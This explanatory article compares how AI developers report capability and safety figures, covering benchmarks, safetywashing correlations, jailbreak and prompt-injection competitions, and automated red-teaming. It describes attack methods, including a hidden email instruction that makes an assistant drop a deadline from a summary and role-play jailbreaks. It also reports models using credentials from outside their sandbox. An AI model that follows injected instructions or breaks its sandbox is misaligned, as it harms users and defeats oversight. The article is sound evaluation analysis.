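# Comparing the safety of language models from their developers' published reports

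## What do developers publish about a new model, and which figures concern safety?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to answer questions, write prose and produce code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell access to such models, and the newer ones also work as agents that read email, browse the web, run commands and edit files for a user. With each new model, the developer usually publishes a document on how it built and tested the system. The document includes scores on academic and professional tests as well as results of tests for harmful behaviour. Buyers, journalists and officials compare several companies' documents to judge whose model is safer. These comparisons work only if the figures measure the same thing, but they often measure different kinds of things.

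### The documents and their readers

Developers publish technical reports, system cards and model cards about new models, all called *developer reports* here. Google splits its material across several documents. A model card gives a simple, structured overview of a model's design and evaluation, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens technical reports to academic papers, with more on capabilities, limitations and benchmark results. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separately covers severe risks, including weapons information, cybersecurity, automated machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in that model's card and 217 in its safety and security report, so someone who reads only the card misses most of the safety testing.

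OpenAI and Anthropic publish nearly everything about a new model in one system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 210 pages, and capability scores fill only about 40 of them. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Anthropic's card for its Opus and Sonnet models at 122 pages. Other developers' reports cover safety much more briefly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives its results on malicious use in one five-row table, though SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from the same developer under a newer name, has separate sections on jailbreaks, refusals, child safety and self-harm.

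The company that sells the model writes the report and runs most of the tests. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations in-house, with outside evaluators for some risks, and that its figures for rival models generally come from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared an earlier Anthropic system card with cards from OpenAI and Google. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they report that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot buy. They also found that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation showed comparable declines.

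Reports also change after publication. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health-benchmark values after a misconfigured test.

People compare these documents because little else is available on the day of a launch. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) put three vendors' scores in one table the day GPT-5.2 came out, and warned that the numbers were the vendors' own. One good score can strongly influence buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggests that the lowest score for hallucination (stating false things as fact) could help sell a model to governments and institutions. Officials have a further reason to compare the documents, because companies promised them this information. Fortune (2025) reported that Google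 committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, and then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

### MMLU, GPQA and HumanEval

A *capability benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score a model's answers for correctness. Three such benchmarks became standard in developer reports.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020. It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 90% in their own fields.

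GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is smaller and much harder. It has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were pursuing doctorates. Guessing again gives 25%. Specialists in a question's field scored 65%, and skilled people from other fields scored 34% with free use of the web. Developers usually quote results on the "Diamond" subset of 198 questions, so each question counts for about half a percentage point. Buntz's table lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 93.2% and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 93.8% on that subset, a gap of about one question.

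HumanEval, by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), consists of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the model a Python function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The problem counts as solved only if the code passes all of a set of automated tests. Guessing would solve almost none of the problems. Chen and colleagues gave no human score, but they likened the problems to simple interview questions for programmers, so a competent programmer ought to solve most of them.

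Leading models now score close to the maximum on these tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts frontier models above 90% on MMLU and HumanEval, and the GPQA Diamond scores that Buntz collected in December 2025 ranged from 87% to 94%. By autumn 2026 Anthropic, at least, had mostly stopped using the three tests. None of them appears in the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* that compares the model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The table instead includes tests of large programming projects (FrontierCode, FrontierSWE), operating a computer (OSWorld), paid freelance work (the Remote Labor Index) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The September card for Fable 5.1 includes MMLU only in a multilingual version. Scores on some newer tests are also close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports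 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

### Three families of figures

A high score on a capability benchmark means the model is better at the task. It does not directly show what the model refuses to do.

A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could help with serious harm if nothing held it back, so a higher score means more hazard. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes one example, a biology exercise, from Anthropic's card. Graders estimated that teams using Claude Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The higher figure suggests a more capable model, but it also brings Mythos 5.2 closer to a threshold for stricter controls.

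Refusals would distort such a measurement, so developers try to remove their effect. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns on a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google's figures for Gemini 4 Carbon's hacking skills come from runs without guardrails. OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound on what the model could do, according to a passage reproduced in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. A model can therefore appear more dangerous merely because it refuses more often, and the commentary suggests that this may explain a few of Astra's large jumps.

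One developer may present a test as a measure of capability while another presents it as a measure of safety. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, as an achievement alongside the mathematics results. Anthropic reports ExploitBench in the cyber chapter of its system card, separate from the chapter on capabilities. OpenAI's system card rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", which led the company to strengthen its protections.

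Those protections are the model's *safeguards* (or guardrails), which include everything that stops harmful use, from refusal training to filters around the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block exploit-writing and most biology research, and an older model answers instead. A hacking score from Mythos therefore measures an ability of the shared model that Fable customers may never get access to. Anthropic also counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. That figure alone doesn't show whether the filters raise fewer false alarms or let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

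*Safety tests* check whether a model does something its developer says it should not do. The simplest tests make a disallowed request openly, and the model should refuse. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, for example one framing that gets the model to answer nearly every question about cyberattacks.

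In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the user is the victim. In one scenario from the study by Dziemian and colleagues, hidden text in a marketing email gets an assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. In the public competition behind the study, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Most scenarios in the competition had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's reply concealed this from the user.

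Some safety tests don't involve an attacker. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

A model could pass every refusal test by refusing everything, so developers also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a safe dose. Some scores combine the two measures. xAI reports that in a biosecurity test by the company LatchBio, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of harmful tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones, and that no other model exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio's headline score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that is zero if either part is zero, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

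Figures in this last family are easy to misread because developers report them in opposite directions. OpenAI gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, while xAI gives the share that succeeded. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had to convert attack success rates into failure rates before checking how closely safety scores follow general capability. A figure may also cover one layer of protection or several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers ranging from trained refusals to filters and account monitoring. The rows below show only whether higher or lower figures are better, and cannot rank the models because they come from different tests.

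| Kind of test | Printed figure | A higher number means |
|---|---|---|
| Open harmful requests | Violation rate of 0.00 for Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Less safe |
| Jailbreaks | Violation rate of 0.01 to 0.02 for Grok 4.20 under user jailbreaks (xAI) | Less safe |
| Jailbreaks, cyber only | 91.5% of requests refused by GPT-6 Astra, 59% by GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Safer |
| Prompt injection | ASR of 0.33 for Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Less safe |
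| Prompt injection | ASR of 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, none for Carbon (Help Net Security) | Less safe |
| Over-refusal | 64.8% of routine tasks completed by Grok 4.6 (xAI) | More useful |

How big an improvement looks also depends on whether the developer reports the attacks that fail or those that succeed. On OpenAI's internal prompt-injection tests, the share of resisted attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of about three and a half percentage points. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about eighteen.

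### Average and worst case

Direction is easy to fix with a subtraction. A deeper difference between capability and security remains. Let *s*(*x*) be 1 if the model handles input *x* properly and 0 if it fails. Then, for a benchmark of *N* questions and an opponent who can find any input in a set *A*,

$$\text{capability score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x_i),\qquad \text{security}=\min_{x\in A}s(x).$$

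The capability score is the average success rate on a fixed set of questions. If a model gets 8% of them wrong, a user occasionally meets an error. Security depends on the worst result an attacker can obtain, and attackers look for failures, reuse the attacks that work and share them. By the strict definition on the right, all 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe scored zero, including the most robust, Claude Opus 4.5, against which 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

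Because a measure on which every model scores zero is not much use, OpenAI reports a less strict one for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. Given *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Suppose each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of succeeding, the rate from OpenAI's prompt-injection tests. The chance that at least one attack would succeed is then 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000. Real attempts are not independent (some ideas never work, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure), so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an excellent average of 99.79% can give little assurance against repeated attempts. In capability testing, retries raise the model's score. Chen and colleagues' early coding model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one try each, and 70.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 tries worked.

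The set *A* also grows with the attacker's skill. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker responds to the defence, for example by reading a refusal and rewording the next request to get around it. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily broke defences with a reported ASR of 0%. A zero on a fixed benchmark, like Gemini 4 Carbon's, means only that none of the attacks in that benchmark worked. Anthropic's statement that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 is closer to a worst-case claim, but its strength depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

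Average scores are still useful when users are not searching for the one phrasing that breaks the model. For a person in distress who asks about self-harm, for example, the share of good responses is close to what matters. However, OpenAI builds its test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so a score of 90% does not mean that one in ten users gets a harmful answer.

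## Can a safety score be a capability score under another name?

A test counts as a safety test because its makers call it one, but it may measure nothing beyond general ability. Researchers can check this by giving many models both safety and capability tests and comparing the rankings, as Ren and colleagues did in 2024. They were worried about *safetywashing*, in which a developer misrepresents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If scores on a "truthfulness" test rise whenever a company trains a larger model, the company can include the rise in the safety chapter of its developer report without having done any safety work.

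### From a table of scores to one number

The main results come from 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including a set of school mathematics problems, a set of medical exam questions and MMLU. Ren and colleagues put the scores in a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with widely scattered scores would not outweigh the rest.

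They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If *v* is a list of 12 weights whose squares add up to 1, the method picks

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\operatorname{Var}(Bv),\qquad c_i=(Bv_1)_i,$$

and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the capabilities score of model *i*. The scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, with zero as the average of the group. This first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the matrix. In other words, a model that did well on one of the 12 benchmarks usually did well on the others, and a single number describes most of the differences between these models.

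Next came the safety tests, on the same models. Higher always meant safer, so on a test of knowledge useful for weapons, for example, each correct answer lowered the score. For every safety test Ren and colleagues then computed Spearman's rank correlation with the capabilities score. For *m* models without ties this is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between model *i*'s place in the capability ranking and its place in the safety ranking. Written as a percentage, ρ is 100% if the two orders are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

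For scale, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests meant to measure much the same thing. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers count anything below 40% as low.

### Which tests followed capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table gives the chat-model results for the main kinds of test.

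| Test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions | 78% |
| Static adversarial text (three tests) | Understanding sentences chosen or altered to mislead | 46% to 82% |
| Bias (CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval, ambiguous BBQ questions) | Stereotypes and unequal treatment | 29%, 33%, −37% |
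| Jailbreaks (three kinds) | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking | −81% to −88% |

GPQA is in the list because its creators also proposed it for research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Developers report it as a capability benchmark, and its 78% correlation with the capabilities score supports that. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with the score even more strongly. MMLU's correlation is 83%, partly because MMLU is one of the benchmarks that make up the score.

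Training computation alone predicted some of these results. Across the 21 chat models for which Ren and colleagues could obtain or estimate it, its correlation with TruthfulQA scores was 83%. A company could apparently have achieved a better truthfulness score by training a bigger model.

The adversarial text tests measure less than their name implies. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an ordinary language-understanding benchmark, and adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences that once fooled much weaker models. It correlated with capability at 66%, while the corresponding GLUE questions without the alterations correlated at 62%. The alterations hardly separated robustness from general ability in these models, whatever they measured in older systems.

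Tests of what a model knows seem to track capability more closely than tests of what it tends to do. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise a wrong act, which is a kind of knowledge, while the sycophancy test measures a tendency. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments had been a poor guide to them throughout.

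### What the values permit one to conclude

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 81% means that in about four out of five randomly chosen pairs of models, the more capable model also has the higher TruthfulQA score. The 81% is not itself a rate of agreement between the two tests. On WMDP, the more capable model has the worse score in more than four pairs out of five. On the jailbreak tests, it does worse in about 60 to 65% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

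A high correlation with general capability means that the test largely repeats the capability ranking, so a better score is weak evidence of any work on safety. A low correlation means that something other than general capability decides the ranking. That could be a real safety property or just noise, since a test that awarded points at random would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues don't claim that a low correlation is a sign of a good test.

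Negative correlations need more careful interpretation. WMDP tests dangerous capabilities with multiple-choice questions, and the study reversed the sign of its scores, so a strong negative correlation with general capability is almost inevitable. The sycophancy result is more informative because being more capable doesn't require a model to flatter its users.

The jailbreak results also depend on which models one includes. For jailbreak prompts written by people, the correlation was −31% among chat models but −79% among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. This is probably because base models have little refusal training, so a weak one scores well mainly by failing to write anything usefully harmful. A correlation therefore holds for a particular test and group of models, and new training methods can change it.

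The study also covers only 26 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA's 81% correlation, and from about −62% to +9% for the −31% correlation. The true uncertainty is larger, because the approximation assumes independent models and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The study is good evidence that TruthfulQA followed capability, but much weaker evidence that capable models were easier to jailbreak, a link that researchers have since examined with newer models.

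Finally, a rank correlation doesn't measure how much the scores change. Suppose two tests both rank models exactly by capability, but scores run from 50 to 95 on one and from 90 to 91 on the other. Only the first could make a gain in capability look like a large gain in safety. Ren and colleagues say that safetywashing requires a high slope, meaning that scores rise steeply with capability, as well as a high correlation. When adamk, Ren and colleagues presented the work on the forum LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that the paper's methods section never mentions slope.

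### The scoring rule can decide the answer

The same questions can yield a capability measure or something else, depending on how testers score them. The clearest case in the study is *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer and *p* the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, the score splits into two parts:

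$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{E[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Their Brier scores still differ, at 0.09 and 0.24, only because the first model is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU questions (reversed so that higher is better) had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration term alone had a 20.1% correlation.

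TruthfulQA shows a similar dependence. When chat models wrote answers in their own words and a judge scored only whether the answers were true, the correlation between score and capability fell to 33%. It was 73% when the answers also had to be informative. If only truth counts, a model can score well without any knowledge by answering "I have no comment", which is never false.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 76% across 20 models, while specificity, the share of safe records the model correctly passes, correlated at only 16%. A more serious problem with F1 is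 that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, although all five could to some degree tell safe records from unsafe ones.

### A correlated test can still measure something real

The obvious objection to this approach is that a safety property can be real even if it correlates with capability. Perhaps capability causes some kinds of safety. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer questions about drug doses. If the model gives fewer false answers, fewer patients come to harm, whether the improvement came from a larger model or from training in honesty.

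Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They expect more capable models to improve anyway on a benchmark that captures a real safety property and also follows capability. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. They add that "increasing capabilities does not improve safety" overall, because the same growth that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge that somebody could misuse.

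Researchers could try to keep the safety tests that correlate with capability and agree on how to use them, for instance by comparing safety methods only on the same underlying model. The Brier score works well enough in that setting. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early research on recognizing corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted away from them. Similarly, the bias test BBQ included questions with a clear answer only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a 77% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

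This objection is persuasive as an argument about research priorities, but it applies only partly to a buyer, who has a different problem. A TruthfulQA score does describe the product. However, most of the information in it is also in the capability table, so anyone who counts both gives the more capable model credit twice. A safety score well above or below what the model's capability predicts would be informative, but developer reports don't normally print that comparison.

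### Later studies with newer models

The models Ren and colleagues tested are now out of date. The best of the 26 were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, and the main analysis left out closed models. In the nearest thing to a replication, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They kept 48 benchmarks for the analysis, dropping four on which the better models barely differed and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings. Their models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V4-flash, but none of the leading models of late 2026.

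Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with tests of other safety topics, ignoring the sign of the correlation. The margin was small, at four percentage points on average and six among models released from October 2024 onward. A question-by-question analysis was consistent with this. Desai and colleagues tested whether they could predict a model's answers better by assuming it had a separate ability for each of two tests instead of one shared ability. Separate abilities improved the predictions no more for an ethics test paired with a capability benchmark than for two capability benchmarks.

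They found that, across models, accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 15 points. In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. The finding matters for developer reports because BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

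Desai and colleagues also found that tests marked by a judge model resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did, and that a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests. Many of the strongest correlations in the 2024 study, positive and negative, came from multiple-choice tests, while a judge marked the jailbreak answers. Test format may therefore explain part of the contrast between the multiple-choice and jailbreak results. Refusals can also distort such correlations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

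For agents, the evidence is mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between models' general rating on the LMArena leaderboard and their tendency to behave unsafely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. In some of these results, weaker models may look safer because they lack the skill to do harm. AgentHarm, for example, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and counts a failed attempt as safe. The small Llama 3.1 8B got the top safety score on it among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared.

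Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can easily produce misleading correlations. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was +2%. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. Anyone who plots capability against safety for the half-dozen models in a launch-day table should therefore expect spurious patterns.

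### What an average hides

The evidence suggests that safety tests measure more than one thing, which makes a single safety number hard to interpret. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted statistical models to the results of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and a good fit required three. One of the three was strictness in refusing, with refusal tests at one end and an over-refusal test at the other. TruthfulQA belonged to a different factor, and its correlation with strictness was 1%. Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to do worse at answering harmless ones, with a correlation of −42%. Averaging refusal and over-refusal scores would therefore partly cancel out a difference that a buyer may care about.

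Mixing capability scores into a safety average makes the problem worse, because the model with the lower safety score can come out ahead. Suppose model A scores 96 and 94 on two capability benchmarks and 70 on a safety test, while model B scores 88 and 84 on capability and 85 on safety. Model A has the higher plain average, but only because two of the three scores measure capability. If capability and safety each get half the weight, model B scores higher.

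| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the three scores | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Half capability, half safety | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| Half and half, with a truthfulness test added to the safety half | 87.5 | 84.3 |

If safety has weight *w*, A scores 95 − 25*w* and B scores 86 − *w*, so they tie at *w* = 37.5%. The plain average gives safety a weight of 33.3%, just below that point, so whoever chose how many capability benchmarks to include also determined the winner.

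The last row shows why the label on a test matters. It adds a truthfulness test and counts it as a safety test. Scores on this test rise with capability, and A gets 90 and B gets 80. With the weights still equal, A wins again, even though neither model's resistance to misuse has changed.

Factual accuracy makes up a third of the 100-point "Safety Score" in Superagent's *Lamb-Bench*, a public ranking from a company that also offers to test customers' own AI products. The rest is split equally between resistance to adversarial prompts and protection of sensitive data. A 12-point advantage in accuracy alone therefore adds 4 points to the total, which is the gap between first place (GPT-4o, with 87) and second (GPT-5, with 83). Superagent measures accuracy while an attacking model tries to manipulate the facts, so this part probably reflects some resistance as well as knowledge. The older GPT-4o's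 lead also suggests that the total does not simply follow capability. But a buyer can't tell from the two totals alone whether GPT-4o resisted more attacks, leaked less data or made fewer factual errors.

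## Do high benchmark scores predict resistance to jailbreaks?

Ren and colleagues studied 26 chat models and found a slight tendency for more capable ones to be easier to jailbreak, but the sample was too small to rule out the opposite. Other groups have since attacked newer models on a much larger scale. Most found that higher-scoring models are somewhat harder to jailbreak, but their estimates of how strong this tendency is vary widely. In one contest between people and AI agents, a model's GPQA score explained about a tenth of the variation in attack success. In an experiment where language models did the attacking, a similar benchmark explained more than four fifths. We can't judge what a benchmark score implies about safety without knowing why these figures differ so much. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

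### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a contest in which members of the public tried to make AI agents break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sponsored it alongside several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight developers.

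Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, a set of rules and some simulated tools. In one, the agent worked as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's record. Attackers talked to the agent directly in some scenarios and used a prompt injection in others. They saw the agent's reply at once, could revise the attack, and competed for $171,800 in prizes. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour.

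Zou and colleagues compared capability with resistance by replaying attacks that had worked on one model against the other models, then plotting each model's average attack success rate against its GPQA score. Replaying is fair in that every model faces the same prompts, but those prompts are fixed, whereas a live attacker can adjust after a refusal.

The graph showed what the researchers call a "non-negligible negative correlation", meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often on higher-scoring models. They gave it little weight because some models didn't fit the pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and beat it on benchmarks, without a matching gain in robustness. Release date showed little or no correlation with attack success.

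Zou and colleagues give no coefficient in their discussion, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097. Xander Davies, who works at the institute, presented the same comparison in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and described a positive trend in which "more capable models tend to be a bit better". R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, and it doesn't show whether the trend is positive or negative. Its square root is 0.31, so given the positive trend Davies described, the correlation is about +0.31 between GPQA and robustness, or −0.31 between GPQA and attack success.

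A correlation of that size is little help in choosing between two models. The model with the higher GPQA score would be more robust in only about 60% of pairs. Using GPQA scores to predict models' attack success rates would make the typical error only 5% smaller than guessing the average rate for every model.

The second competition is the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, in which 464 people attacked 13 models without knowing which model they were attacking. The correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and attack success rates, taken from the live contest and not from replays, was −0.31 (p = 0.3).

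Two contests with different scenarios and mostly different models produced nearly the same number. Both estimates are so uncertain that the close match is partly luck, but they point in the same direction.

### How much 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues call their correlation weak and not statistically significant. It would be easy to read this as proof that capability and robustness are unrelated, which it isn't. For a correlation *r* among *n* models, the usual way to get a 95% interval is to transform *r* so that its error is roughly bell-shaped,

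$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(r),\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

and then to transform both ends back. With *r* = −0.31 and *n* = 13, *z* is −0.32 and the ends are −0.94 and +0.30, so the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. The data are compatible with a fairly strong tendency for capable models to resist attacks, and also with a mild tendency in the opposite direction.

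The p-value means that if there were no relation, about three in ten such contests would still give a correlation at least this far from zero. It does not mean there is a 30% probability that capability doesn't matter. With only 13 models, even a true correlation of −0.5 would give a significant result at the conventional threshold in only about 40% of contests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31, researchers would need about 80 models, and more in practice because models from the same developer are not independent.

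In a smaller study, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and the usual measure of its size) on the same 250 prompts. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, with a p-value of 0.12. They list among their contributions that size "does not predict adversarial robustness", but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no relation. The correlation is twice as strong as the one in the contests, and the same rough method gives an interval from −0.94 to +0.22, so seven models are too few to settle the question. Niloy and Rahaman also call their attack success rates provisional because they have not yet checked their judge against human labels.

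Dziemian and colleagues have another argument for their view that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

Comparing Gemini with Kimi K2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kimi K2 can't process images and so wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Gemini did worst in those scenarios, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in the scenarios where it called tools. Dziemian and colleagues say that without the computer-use scenarios Gemini would still rank as the most vulnerable model, but by a substantially smaller margin. The broader pattern is better evidence, because attacks had notably low success rates against all the Claude and GPT-5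 models but not against other developers' models with similar GPQA scores.

Within a family, more capable models did seem more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the largest model of its generation, compared with 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. But these are only five models, and three models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

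The GPQA scores are another source of error. Most came from the research group Epoch AI, while the contest ran most models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model's GPQA score and its attack success rate may therefore come from different configurations of the model.

### Automated attackers and the capability gap

The closest link between capability and resistance comes from an experiment in which language models attacked other language models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), 22 open models attacked 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusal training, because a model that refused to write a jailbreak would look like an incompetent attacker.

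The attacks imitate people by using role-play, persuasion and conversations that lead gradually to the request. Typically the attacking model writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker uses the score to improve the prompt. Panfilov and colleagues tried four such methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and a separate judge then scored the replies. For each target, they used the highest success rate any attacker achieved.

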